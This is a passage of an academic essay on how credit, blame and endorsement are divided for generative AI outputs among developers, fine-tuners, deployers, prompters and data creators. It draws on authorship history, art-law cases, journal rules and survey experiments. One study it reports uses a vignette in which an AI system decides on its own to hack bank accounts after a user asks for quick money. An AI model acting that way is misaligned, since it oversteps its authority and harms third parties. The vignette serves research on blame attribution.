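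Two parties can also fully control the same thing. If a bank vault needs two keys, each keyholder can keep it shut, and neither one's power reduces the other's. Similarly, a developer and a prompter can each prevent a harmful picture. If control were zero-sum, a developer could reduce its share by giving users more settings, even while keeping all its power to block pictures. Khosrowi and colleagues are mainly comparing prompters with systems when they make this claim, and they acknowledge that developers and data creators can have control too.

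### When an innocent prompt returns racist images

Suppose Jake types a harmless prompt into Stable Diffusion and, to his surprise, gets pictures full of racist stereotypes. Khosrowi and colleagues find it implausible to hold him responsible, and they are right, at least until he publishes the pictures. They use the case to argue for counting the system among the creators, since otherwise there may be a responsibility gap. But counting it does not close the gap, because Stable Diffusion cannot apologise, pay compensation or decide to do better. Someone has to correct it, and the developer is usually best placed to do so.

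However, the developer scores low on the framework for any particular picture, because its contribution is indirect. If blame followed the same scores, the developer would also get little blame, which would excuse developers far too easily. The trouble with a biased model is how often it produces biased pictures, and no single picture reveals that. If one harmless prompt in a thousand returned a racist image, a service handling ten million prompts a day would produce 10,000 racist images daily. Each prompter sees only a few pictures, while the developer can measure the rate before release and try to reduce it.

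The 2023 version based developers' accountability on their indirect part in creation. Khosrowi and colleagues added a better reason in 2024. Developers have "global causal powers" to steer a system away from whole kinds of output, and these powers may make them responsible for bias or toxicity even though they are not co-creators. This avoids the bad result by setting aside the directness discount, so the scores alone can't show who is responsible for a harm.

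Khosrowi and colleagues also argue that the tool view shifts too much responsibility onto users. They report that large technology companies used the tool view when lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, to push obligations onto deployers and users. But the tool view doesn't require this shift, because the maker of a tool is still responsible for its defects, such as a weak rung on a ladder.

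In the false photograph, the prompter scores high on leadership and directness, and the photographer has a fair claim to be a co-creator because the image closely copies the original. Khosrowi and colleagues would presumably let the photographer refuse that role, as Jamal may. The deployer scores low, even on control. Khosrowi and colleagues count unused control in a prompter's favour if she would have corrected a bad result, but this deployer had no filter and would not have stepped in. That is a good reason to give it no credit for the picture, but if it could easily have blocked the request, not doing so is a reason to blame it.

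## Putting one's name to a work

The collective Obvious signed *Edmond de Belamy* with a formula instead of a name, but its members still presented the portrait as theirs and sold it. They endorsed it, meaning they accepted it as their own. People usually endorse a work by putting their name to it, whether or not they made it. A president who delivers a speech that an aide wrote endorses every line without having written any. The aide may dislike the final version and ask never to be linked with it.

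A name on a work can mean that the person made it, takes responsibility for it, or both. Many disputes start when a buyer or reader takes the name in one sense and the person who supplied it meant the other.

### Names and punishment

In the lecture *What is an Author?* (1969), the philosopher Michel Foucault claimed that speeches and books acquired real authors, apart from mythical and important religious figures, only when the authorities could punish someone for them. He argued that texts became property later, with the copyright rules of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. He also distinguished signing from authorship, since a private letter has a signatory but no author.

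Foucault gave no dates or cases for the claim about punishment. Wilson (2004), in *Foucault on the 'question of the author'*, points out that Foucault had expressly set aside the social history of authorship. Early printing laws provide a rough test of the claim, and some of them support it. In 1546 Henry VIII issued *A Proclamation for the abolishing of English Books*, which banned religious books published under the names of William Tyndale, Miles Coverdale and others, and ordered people to hand them in for burning. A list of books banned during his reign attributes one to John Bale, "naming himself Harrison", so whoever drew up the list had recognised the name as false. France required authors' names on title pages in 1618, although Rideau (2010), in *Commentary on the book trade regulations of 1618*, considers this a provisional and pragmatic measure. In England, a decree of the Star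 Chamber, a royal court, went further. The text, given by Rushworth in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, required every book, ballad or portrait to carry the names of its printer, its author and the person who had ordered the printing. Offenders could lose their stock and presses and go to prison.

Other English rules focused more on the printer. The *Proclamation against Erroneous Books* of 1530 required printers of new English books on Scripture to add their own name and that of the official who had examined the text. Under the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, printers always had to give their own name, but the author's only if the licenser asked for it. Even John Milton, who attacked licensing in *Areopagitica* (1644), accepted a register of printers' and authors' names, "or at least the Printers", in a passage that Barker quotes in *The Tremulous Private Body*. A printer with a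 heavy press and a shop was probably easier to find than a writer. The authorities wanted someone to answer for the book, whether or not that person had written it.

On 29 January 1642, the House of Commons ordered printers to publish nothing without the author's name and consent. Anyone who disobeyed would face proceedings "as both the Author and Printer thereof", so a printer who left out the author's name became liable as the author too. The consent requirement also gave writers some protection against having their names put on books they had not agreed to publish.

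Writers could choose to take on the same responsibility. Rose (2009), in *The Public Sphere and the Emergence of Copyright*, describes the title page of *Areopagitica*, which has Milton's name in large type but does not name a printer or licenser. Rose thinks this presented Milton as solely responsible for the tract.

Readers and booksellers wanted names for reasons other than punishment. In about 1503, the Paris publisher Antoine Vérard issued a book by Jean Bouchet as the work of Sebastian Brant, a German whose *Ship of Fools* was hugely popular. Bouchet sued and won compensation, according to Brown's *Poets, Patrons, and Printers* (1995). In 1504 the poet André de la Vigne obtained a ruling that stopped other Paris printers from selling an anthology of his and others' verse for ten months. Both men were defending an interest in their writings almost three centuries before the copyright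 rules that Foucault had in mind. Brown argues that the transgressors in these years were often the publishers. Foucault's own lecture also raises a difficulty for his claim, because he says that medieval readers accepted scientific statements as true only if they came with a name such as Pliny's, which served as a guarantee rather than a way to punish him.

Foucault was therefore right about one reason states insisted on names, but names were also used to sell books and to vouch for their contents. An AI company has these last two reasons to put its brand on an assistant, whether or not it welcomes the state's reason.

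### A signature as a guarantee

Under article 3 of a French decree of 3 March 1981 against fraud in art sales, a seller who states that a work bears an artist's signature or stamp guarantees that the artist made it, unless the seller expressly reserves the question of authenticity. Giving the artist's name directly before the title has the same effect. Some weaker phrases carry a lesser guarantee. A seller who uses "attribué à" (attributed to) guarantees that the work dates from the artist's working life and that there are serious grounds for thinking the artist made it. Christie's warranty, by contrast, excludes such headings.

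In 2005 the Cour de cassation, which had ended the Guino case, applied article 3 to a work sold as Daniel Spoerri's. Spoerri was a Swiss artist known for gluing the remains of meals to boards and hanging them on the wall. At one exhibition, he invited visitors to make such a picture and gave them a certificate of licence to stick on the back. An eleven-year-old made one from dishes and other objects. An auctioneer later catalogued it as "Daniel Spoerri. My breakfast 1972" and described it as signed and dated on the back. The buyer, Mr Brossard, paid 38,325 francs, then learned who had made it and sued to cancel the sale.

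The appeal court rejected his claim. It reasoned that an artist's own hand is neither necessary nor sufficient for a picture to be "by" that artist, and that buyers could read the label on the back. The Cour de cassation overturned this judgment on 15 November. It took "creator" in the decree to mean the person who personally executes a work, so the catalogue had guaranteed something false and led Brossard into an excusable mistake. The auctioneer also had a duty to name the true maker, and the label on the back did not fulfil it.

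The appeal court had a point about art, since Sol LeWitt's wall drawings count as his although other people drew them. But Brossard's complaint was about what the catalogue had led him to believe. Spoerri's endorsement was genuine, because he had issued the certificate. A catalogue entry reading "made by a visitor under licence from Daniel Spoerri" would have let bidders decide what that endorsement was worth to them. Still, the court's strict reading causes problems for artists who never meant to work by hand. An auctioneer who sold the wax pope as Cattelan's without mentioning Druet would apparently be giving a false guarantee, even though copyright law presumes that Cattelan is the author.

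The decree also requires sellers to mark copies as reproductions. According to the report of *Guy X. v. Le Musée Rodin* (2017), omitting this notice does not in itself infringe the author's rights, but it can help establish infringement if the seller meant buyers to take the copy for an authentic work. A missing notice can therefore be evidence of the seller's intent.

### Refusing a name

Peter Doig, a British painter whose pictures sell for millions, had to go to court to keep his name off a picture. Robert Fletcher, a retired Canadian prison officer, owned a desert landscape signed "Pete Doige 76". Fletcher had bought it from an inmate for $100 and believed the inmate was the young Doig (Duray, *Chicago judge rules Peter Doig 'absolutely did not paint' disputed work*, 2016). When Doig denied this, Fletcher and the dealer Peter Bartlow sued him for wrongly interfering with their attempt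 to sell the picture. They wanted $7.9 million and a declaration that he had painted it (HHR Art Law, *Judge Feinerman Finally Credits Doig's Voice*, 2016).

Doig spent heavily on his defence and identified the real painter, Pete Edward Doige, who had died. After a seven-day trial in 2016, a federal judge in Chicago ruled for Doig. The judge acknowledged from the bench that both sides' stories had gaps, as one would expect after 40 years, but found the evidence conclusive. *United States judge sides with artist* (Safo, 2016) reports that the judge also recognised Doig's right to say that a painting was not his.

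That right was easy to uphold here because Doig was telling the truth. The case does not show that a painter may ruin an owner's sale by falsely denying having made the picture. Disowning a work does not require such a lie, since an artist can admit to having made it and still refuse to have their name on it.

The American sculptor Cady Noland has disowned her own work more than once. In 2011 Sotheby's was about to auction her *Cowboys Milking*, a silkscreen print on aluminium, when she said that its corners were damaged and that she no longer wanted her name attached to it. Sotheby's withdrew the work. Its owner, the dealer Marc Jancou, sued and lost, because his contract allowed the auction house to withdraw a lot if there was doubt about its attribution. Although nobody doubted that Noland had made the work, the loss of her endorsement was enough to make it unsaleable as a Noland, at least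 at that auction.

Noland's *Log Cabin*, a timber façade from 1990, rotted after years outdoors in Germany, and a conservator replaced the logs without consulting her. When a collector agreed to buy it for $1.4 million in 2014, she wrote to him that it was not an artwork, and he tried to get his money back. She later sued over the repair, but a federal judge in New York dismissed her case in 2020, partly because the repair had been done in Germany.

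Noland relied on the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which lets artists stop others from naming them as the author of a work of visual art they did not create. They can also have their name removed from a work they did create if someone has distorted, mutilated or otherwise modified it in a way that would harm their honour or reputation. A change of taste or ordinary ageing is not enough. The Act protects only originals and signed, numbered editions of up to 200 copies. It also excludes works that copyright does not protect, so it does not help a prompter whose picture has no human author under American law. Discussing Doig's case, the law blog Art Law Report argued that an artist's right to stop others from using their name is also of limited help when the owner of a picture sues the artist for denying authorship.

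Removing one's name from a work changes who vouches for it from then on, but not who made it. If a badly designed sculpture fell on a museum visitor, the sculptor could not escape blame by disowning it afterwards.

### Accountability in science

Scientific journals expect authors to contribute to a paper and to endorse it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. The committee added the last condition in 2013. A head of department who only signs the paper does not qualify as an author, and a technician who only collected data should be named in the acknowledgements.

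Being accountable in this sense means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity. It does not make every author guilty of one colleague's fraud. If a statistician invents figures, a surgeon who is also an author must help find out what happened, but may have done nothing wrong.

Some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in late 2022. *Nature* and then the committee ruled this out in 2023, arguing that a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a paper. This argument applies however much the system contributed. Even a program that supplied the central idea could not answer a reader's letter about the data, explain an error on its own behalf or lose standing over a false result.

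Journals publish papers by researchers who died before publication. Those researchers could accept responsibility while they were alive, and surviving colleagues can usually answer questions about their contributions. A chatbot can't accept responsibility, so the people who used it must take responsibility for its text from the start. The journals' rule therefore determines who is responsible for the paper, but not how much credit the system deserves.

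### Who endorses a chatbot's answer

A company can put its own brand on an assistant while disclaiming the accuracy of the answers and assigning them to the user. In its terms of use of December 2024, for example, OpenAI transferred to users whatever rights it had in the output, warned that the output might be wrong, and told users to check it before using or sharing it.

Transferring the rights to a work does not transfer endorsement of it. Fletcher owned the desert landscape, but that gave him no claim to Doig's name. Likewise, a user may own an answer, to the extent that anyone can, and still think it is nonsense. The user endorses the answer by pasting it into a report and signing the report, and until then the only name associated with the answer is the company's.

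The disclaimer does weaken the guarantee attached to that name, just as the French decree lets a seller avoid the guarantee with an express reservation. But a reservation in an auction catalogue concerns one picture, so bidders know which lot to doubt. A warning beneath every answer applies equally to the capital of France and to the dose of a heart drug, so users know that the assistant makes mistakes but not where. The warning also counts for less if the company has used advertisements to encourage people to rely on the assistant for the task it got wrong, much as the label on the back of the Spoerri could not correct the catalogue.

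A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which another page of the airline's website contradicted. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason Moffatt should have checked one page against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages. Some laws go further and assign responsibility based on the name itself. The European Union, for example, treats certain firms that sell another company's product under their own name as its manufacturer.

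Still, a company endorses its assistant, not each answer in the way Milton endorsed his tract, since nobody at the company has read the answers. If it advertises that 98% of answers are correct and the assistant gives a million answers a day, users should expect about 20,000 wrong ones daily. One wrong answer does not break that promise, though it may do harm for which the company is responsible on other grounds. A true accuracy of 90% would break the promise, and small print would hardly excuse the company.

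The prompter who publishes the false photograph as real vouches that the bribe happened, even from an anonymous account. The fine-tuner who released the adapted model under a name has endorsed the model but not this picture. The deployer's logo in a corner would show viewers which service made the image, but few would take it as a statement that the bribe happened. The photographer has the most to lose from a misplaced name, because a credit line carried over from the original would make the photographer appear to vouch for the false version.

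### Taking the credit and refusing the blame

A company might announce that its assistant had recognised a rare illness that several doctors missed. If the assistant then overlooked an obvious illness in another patient, the company might reply that the answers belong to users and that nobody should rely on them. Many people would find this inconsistent, and could argue that whoever takes credit for an AI system's successes should not be allowed to refuse blame for its failures.

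The objection rests on more than a dislike of hypocrisy. The second patient may have trusted the assistant because of the announcement, and many legal systems have a doctrine that can stop people from going back on a statement after others have reasonably relied on it. English-speaking lawyers call this estoppel. A company that keeps the gains from successes and leaves users with the losses from failures also has too little reason to prevent failures.

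But deserving credit for something does not make someone responsible for everything that happens to it or through it. An engineer can be proud of a bridge and bear no blame when a drunken captain rams it with a barge. A developer may likewise deserve praise for an assistant's medical skill even if it had no way to stop a user from asking about invented symptoms. If claiming any credit removed every defence, developers would take the blame for harms they could not have prevented. Companies would soon learn to claim less credit, and the most secretive one would be the safest from blame.

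This objection defeats the general rule, but not the narrower rule that a party claiming credit for a particular ability should not be able to deny that the ability is its concern. The company that advertised its assistant's diagnoses could still show that the patient had lied about the symptoms, or that it had tested the assistant carefully and published an honest error rate. But it could not argue that it had never offered diagnosis. The rule removes only that excuse, and whether the company was at fault remains open.

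Secrecy needs a separate solution, and in 1642 the House of Commons adopted one by treating the printer of an anonymous book as its author. Under a modern version, whoever offers an AI system to the public without naming anyone responsible for it could be held responsible themselves, however little credit they had claimed.

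## Why credit and blame follow different rules

A user can, without inconsistency, deserve blame for a bad output and almost no credit for a good one. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued for this in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls their argument influential. By contrast, a company that boasts of its assistant's successes and disowns its failures looks inconsistent.

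1. A person can deserve blame for a bad result through carelessness alone, without having intended it.
2. To deserve credit for a good result, a person must put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice.
3. People can use a language model carelessly, and with little effort or talent.
4. Therefore they can deserve blame for a harmful output but little credit for a useful one.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a guide to edible mushrooms, skims the result and posts it online. If the guide is accurate, readers benefit, but the person who posted it has done little to earn their admiration. If it lists a deadly species as edible and a reader dies, that person is to blame for not checking, even though they meant no harm.

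The first premise is hard to dispute, but it states only the minimum needed for someone to deserve some blame. Someone who knew the guide was wrong and posted it anyway would deserve much more blame than someone who skimmed it. Someone who asked a mushroom expert to check it might deserve none, even if the expert missed the error. The argument therefore doesn't show that a careless user deserves full blame.

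The second premise is less secure. A passer-by who smells smoke and presses a fire alarm may save fifty people with no talent and a second's effort, and still deserves their thanks. But the passer-by has not earned the kind of credit people give for an achievement, such as winning a race. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mostly mean credit for achievements, since one of their examples is an exam paper that a student got from ChatGPT. Blame for the mushroom guide is moral criticism, so the argument compares credit for an achievement with blame for a moral failing.

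If credit and blame are both about achievement, the asymmetry between them largely disappears. An essay from ChatGPT, whether brilliant or dull, does not show how well the student writes. If credit and blame are both moral, an asymmetry remains, but effort has little to do with it. Someone who publishes a guide after only skimming it takes the same risk with readers' lives whether or not the guide turns out to be accurate, and earns no moral praise for being lucky.

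A person who photocopied a stranger's mushroom guide would be in the same position, even with no AI involved. Language models make this position far more common because anyone can now get a competent text on almost any subject in seconds.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to change work. If people mostly supervise systems that write the reports they once wrote themselves, useful reports will keep appearing, but few will count as anyone's achievement, which they call an achievement gap. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) warns that users will be "losing on both sides", because they take full responsibility for the results but share the credit with the system. This is hardly unfair to someone who chose to use a chatbot to save work. The complaint is stronger for an employee whose manager requires the system and then doubles the number of reports to check. Checking takes skill too, but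 its successes are hard to notice, because a report looks like any other correct report once a reviewer has caught a serious error in it.

### Developers, fine-tuners and data creators

Users can get an output with very little effort, but base developers put years of skilled work into a model. That work earns them credit for the model as a whole, but little for any particular output. However, a developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model can be to blame for particular answers that nobody at the company has seen. A dataset maker may spend months filtering pictures and still be to blame for ignoring a warning that the collection contains stolen medical photographs.

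Fine-tuners vary more in the credit and blame they deserve. Someone who follows a ready-made recipe to remove a model's safety training, then publishes the result, has achieved little but may be to blame for a lot. An illustrator who fine-tunes a model on twenty years of her own drawings has contributed great skill, mostly through the drawings she made before the model existed.

For most data creators, the asymmetry is reversed. A photographer deserves some credit if her skill is visible in an output, but she deserves no blame, because she was not careless and did not know how others would use her picture. An exception is someone who uploads false medical advice in the hope that models will learn it.

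The prompter who requested the false photograph knew that the bribe never happened, so blaming them does not depend on showing that they were careless. They also earn no credit for skill, because they only typed one request. The deployer would be to blame only if it was careless, which depends on whether it had reason to expect such requests.

### Public judgements in four countries

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public judges users in this way. In 2023 they surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post before putting it online. Robin either wrote the post without AI, got it from a standard language model, or got it from a personalised model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information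 or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

The table gives the differences in average ratings. An asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Comparison | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard model against no AI | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 | no data |
| Credit: personalised against standard model | +14.3 | +17.6 | +5.1* | +17.6 |
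| Blame: standard model against no AI | +11.4 | +5.5* | −3.1* | no data |
| Blame: personalised against standard model | +1.8* | −2.7* | +5.3 | +3.7* |

In three of the four countries, participants gave Robin 12 to 25 fewer points of credit for using a standard model than for using no AI, but they did not reliably blame Robin less. A programming error spoiled the no-AI results in the fourth country, Singapore. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI, which Earp and colleagues had not expected. In China, the extra blame for using the personalised model disappeared once Earp and colleagues took account of participants' experience with AI and attitudes to it.

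Blame ratings were higher than credit ratings in every country, but Earp and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison because people rated credit and blame on different scales. The comparisons in the table each use a single scale, so they are better evidence that AI use lowers credit and leaves blame roughly unchanged.

Participants gave Robin about as much credit for writing the post with the personalised model as for writing it without AI. Some explained that the post drew on Robin's own past work. This suggests that people would also give credit to the illustrator who fine-tuned a model on her drawings. But Robin both created the training data and prompted the model, so the experiment cannot show which role earned the credit. Someone who fine-tuned a model on a rival's blog would presumably get less credit.

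These results also give people a reason to hide their use of AI. Porsdam Mann and colleagues disclosed how they used a model for their own article and attached their prompts, and they want other authors to do the same. An author who does this can expect less credit if the work is good and, in Britain at least, more blame if it is bad. That is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, as they also propose journals do, because a voluntary rule would mostly penalise honest authors.

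### The ghost picture

Robin had no human collaborators. Epstein and colleagues, prompted by the sale of *Edmond de Belamy*, asked people to judge several makers at once. In their story, thousands of people upload pictures to a website, knowing artists will use them. A technologist, Timmy, creates image software. An artist, Alice, uses it to blend the uploaded pictures of people into a ghost and add it to a scene from the news. A curator, Casey, picks one of the results and takes it to auction.

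Some participants read that the picture sold for $400,000 and made headlines. Others read that it broke copyright law, and that a court cancelled the sale and imposed a $400,000 fine. Everyone rated the responsibility of the crowd, the technologist, the artist, the curator and the AI on a scale from 1 to 7, then divided the money or the fine among the four human roles.

The first experiment also measured how humanlike its 127 participants thought the software was, by asking them how smart it was and how much it felt, anticipated and planned things. Participants above the median on this measure rated the AI's responsibility at 4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 for those below it. The two ratings were more strongly correlated when the picture led to a fine (0.50) than when it sold (0.21). Participants who saw the software as more humanlike also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible,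 and held the artist about as responsible as other participants did.

In the second experiment, with 320 people, Epstein and colleagues varied the description of the software. Some participants read about ImageBrush, a tool that carries out Alice's commands. Others read about SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from Alice. The SARA description increased the responsibility participants assigned to the AI and the technologist and reduced the artist's. It also shifted money from the artist to the technologist. Obvious and Christie's had promoted the portrait in similar language, which probably directed credit away from Obvious and towards the programmers.

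*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that, in cases of harm, participants who stressed the AI's own role in a decision also tended to blame its developer more. A company that describes a failure as the system's own decision may therefore attract more blame, although this correlation cannot prove it.

However, Epstein and colleagues changed more than the wording. Alice plans the picture and makes the ghost herself in the tool version, while SARA does both in the agent version. Participants who gave Alice less credit may have noticed that she did less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate what the system does from the humanlike language used to describe it.

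In every version, people ranked the humans in the same order for both the sale and the fine, with the artist first, then the curator, technologist and crowd. This is compatible with the asymmetry, because Alice and Casey both worked on the picture and both made choices that led to the infringement. A story about an artist who did almost nothing would have been a better test.

The experiments also predate image generators that take typed prompts. Someone using one today may do both Alice's and Casey's jobs in under a minute. The story also has no separate fine-tuner or deployer.

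*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2025) studied a prompt-based generator by holding an art competition with cash prizes for the ten best entries. The 432 participants made pictures, judged them or did both. They thought that making AI art takes creativity and effort but not skill. They were most likely to name the users and the artists whose work had trained the model as authors, and less likely to name the company or the model itself.

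The training artists ranked much higher here than Epstein's crowd, who came last. One possible reason is that the crowd knew artists would use their pictures, whereas few artists agreed to let their work train a model. People may also think better of "artists" than of strangers who upload images. In any case, the two results do not contradict each other, because being an author is not the same as being responsible.

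Participants in the competition overrated their own pictures when prize money depended on the rating. Yet those who had made pictures were less likely than the judges to consider the user an author. Lima and colleagues suggest that these participants may have realised authorship can bring liability as well as benefits.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a passenger who shouts about a cancelled flight at an airline employee who had nothing to do with the cancellation.

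In an AI pipeline, the nearest person is usually the prompter or an employee who passes on an output. Some of these people deserve blame for being careless, but others only look careless. A doctor who has thirty seconds to approve each report a system writes will miss errors, but the hospital that set the pace may be more at fault than she is.

People don't always blame the nearest person. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 159 British and American participants one of two stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In the first, a malicious user orders the hack. The developer had learned in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it to stay ahead of competitors. In the second, the user only asks for money quickly and then goes shopping, and the system decides to hack the accounts.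 In this story, the developer had not done enough security testing. The average blame ratings, from 0 to 100, were as follows:

| | User orders the hack | User asks for quick money |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |

The developer got heavy blame in both stories despite being far from the theft. An earlier group, who read the second story without a developer in it, gave the user a blame score of 49.7. Adding a careless developer therefore seems to have reduced the user's blame, even though the new version also mentioned that the user had left the system unsupervised.

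But Carro and Lagnado told their participants what the developer had done wrong. The airline passenger knows only the employee at the desk, and most victims of an AI error know just as little. The experiment shows that people can blame someone other than the nearest person when they have the facts, but it doesn't show how often they do so without the facts.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to blame that people first assign to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. About 36% gave the system some fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

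Three jurors first divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. They then divided it again without the system. One juror moved the system's 15% to the company. Another raised the three remaining shares in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which lowered the company's share and more than doubled the victim's, although nothing in the story had changed.

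In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the system, the company did not take on the system's full share. These include judgements like the second juror's, which kept the proportions as they were. In 27% of the same group, the victim or the user gained more blame than a proportional increase would explain. Those 26 judgements are about 7% of all the judgements Nguyen and colleagues could use. Every juror went through the same two rounds, so some of these changes may be ordinary second thoughts. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that removing the AI pushes blame onto the people nearest the harm.

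The jurors mostly blamed those who should and could have prevented the harm. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties who, in a juror's view, had both contributed unintentionally. When one party had a greater duty or ability to prevent the harm, that party got at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. The result supports the first premise of the asymmetry, since the jurors readily assigned fault to parties they believed had not intended harm.

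### Public opinion and fairness

Epstein and colleagues call their findings "not straightforwardly prescriptive." They do not think public opinion about accountability should translate directly into policy, but they consider it useful for predicting how people will react to a policy and for opening a debate. Lima and colleagues add that people are more willing to obey laws that match their intuitions, and that copyright can encourage creative work only if potential creators understand it.

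Surveys can also check claims about what people ordinarily think. Porsdam Mann and colleagues base their argument on traditional theories of blame, so the asymmetry might still be correct even if the public had excused Robin for using AI, but its defenders could not present it as common sense. Their survey support comes from online respondents in a few countries, and even among these, the Chinese answers differ from the others.

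Even a unanimous survey would not show whether people assign credit and blame fairly. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the AI gave the vague instruction to make money and a human decided to hack the bank. Participants gave that human 93.9 points of blame, compared with 73.8 for an AI that had made the same decision. The ratings don't show whether participants were right to blame the AI less, because it cannot be responsible in the way a person can, or were too harsh on the human.

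Calling the airline passenger's anger misplaced also requires a moral principle, such as that nobody should be blamed for something they could not have prevented. Even if every passenger in the queue blamed the employee at the desk, the employee would still have had no power over the flight.

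## Foresight, intention and the claim that nobody is to blame

If people are not to blame for what they could not have prevented, there may be nobody to blame for some harmful AI outputs. Two arguments lead to this conclusion, one based on the number of people involved and the other on how machines learn.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Thompson (1980) pointed out that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. This is known as the problem of many hands.

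1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.
2. When many people contribute to an outcome, each can often say that it would have happened anyway, or that they did not know what the others were doing.
3. Therefore there may be nobody who is responsible for the outcome.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) accepts the first premise but resists the conclusion. He explains that "someone else would have done it" can't be a good excuse because every possible replacement could use it too. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. An oil company executive who didn't foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure can't use that excuse if the executive should have known that such mistakes were probable, for instance because crews had strong incentives to finish quickly.

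In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, raised a different problem, about machines that learn.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about what it will do and can control it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine controls it through its design, and the operating manual passes that control to the operator.
3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, so neither maker nor operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
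4. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does in that situation.

Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and its maker could not have predicted it, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and therefore faces a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

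### When several firms share the work

Both arguments become more plausible when different firms run the stages of a pipeline. A dataset maker can say that the developer would otherwise have collected the same web pages itself, and a deployer can say that users would have gone to a competitor. They may also be telling the truth when they say they did not know of a risk. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, users may not learn of a risk because of commercial confidentiality, because the firm that created it has not noticed it, or because it arises only when several firms' technologies interact.

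Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* gives an example of such an interaction. Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when the road is clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so Carol could have tested her software on ordinary tyres without seeing a crash.

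Splitting the pipeline also separates knowledge from control. A base developer can retrain its model but may never see what a deployer's customers do with it, while the deployer sees the problems but may be unable to retrain the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that it is hard to blame one individual for what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) do, because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over them. But incomplete control does not excuse everyone. When two speeding drivers collide, both are at fault even though each controlled only one car.

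Today's models fit Matthias's argument less well than his lift does in one respect. The lift kept learning after installation, whereas the weights of most chatbots and image generators stay the same between updates, so a developer can test the model that people will use, though not everything they might type.

### Hilbert's five layers

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the journal PNAS on 30 October, Hilbert (2026) replies that human intentions lie behind every AI output. Hilbert is a communication researcher who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms. He points out that a machine cannot learn until someone chooses its objective function, the formula whose value training is meant to raise or lower. For *Edmond de Belamy*, this was the formula that Obvious put on the canvas. Hilbert divides the choices people make into five layers.

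| Layer | Who makes the choices | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investor, developer | What training rewards |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | Data, network design, use of human feedback |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Audience, system prompt, safeguards, warnings |
| 3. Use | User | The request |
| 4. Care after deployment | User, operator | Whether to watch for harm and correct it |

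The table has no row for dataset makers or fine-tuners, but they belong in layer 1 because their choices shape what a model learns. Data creators usually make no choices about the system, so they don't belong in the table.

Hilbert grades each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He borrows four categories from criminal law, ranked from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Negligence covers people who did not know of a risk but should have.

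Hilbert illustrates the grading with dice. The manufacturer of a perfectly loaded die, which can land on only one face, intends that result. The manufacturer of a fair die chooses the probabilities but not the result of any roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. The manufacturer did not intend any such streak but could foresee that some would occur, and a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person rolling. Hilbert puts the chance of a streak at 0.01%, which is about right for one chosen number. For any number, it is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. If a million people each rolled five times, the manufacturer could expect about 770 streaks but could not predict who would get them.

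In this comparison, a language model is a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chooses the data and training that make some answers more likely than others, but not the model's answer to a particular user.

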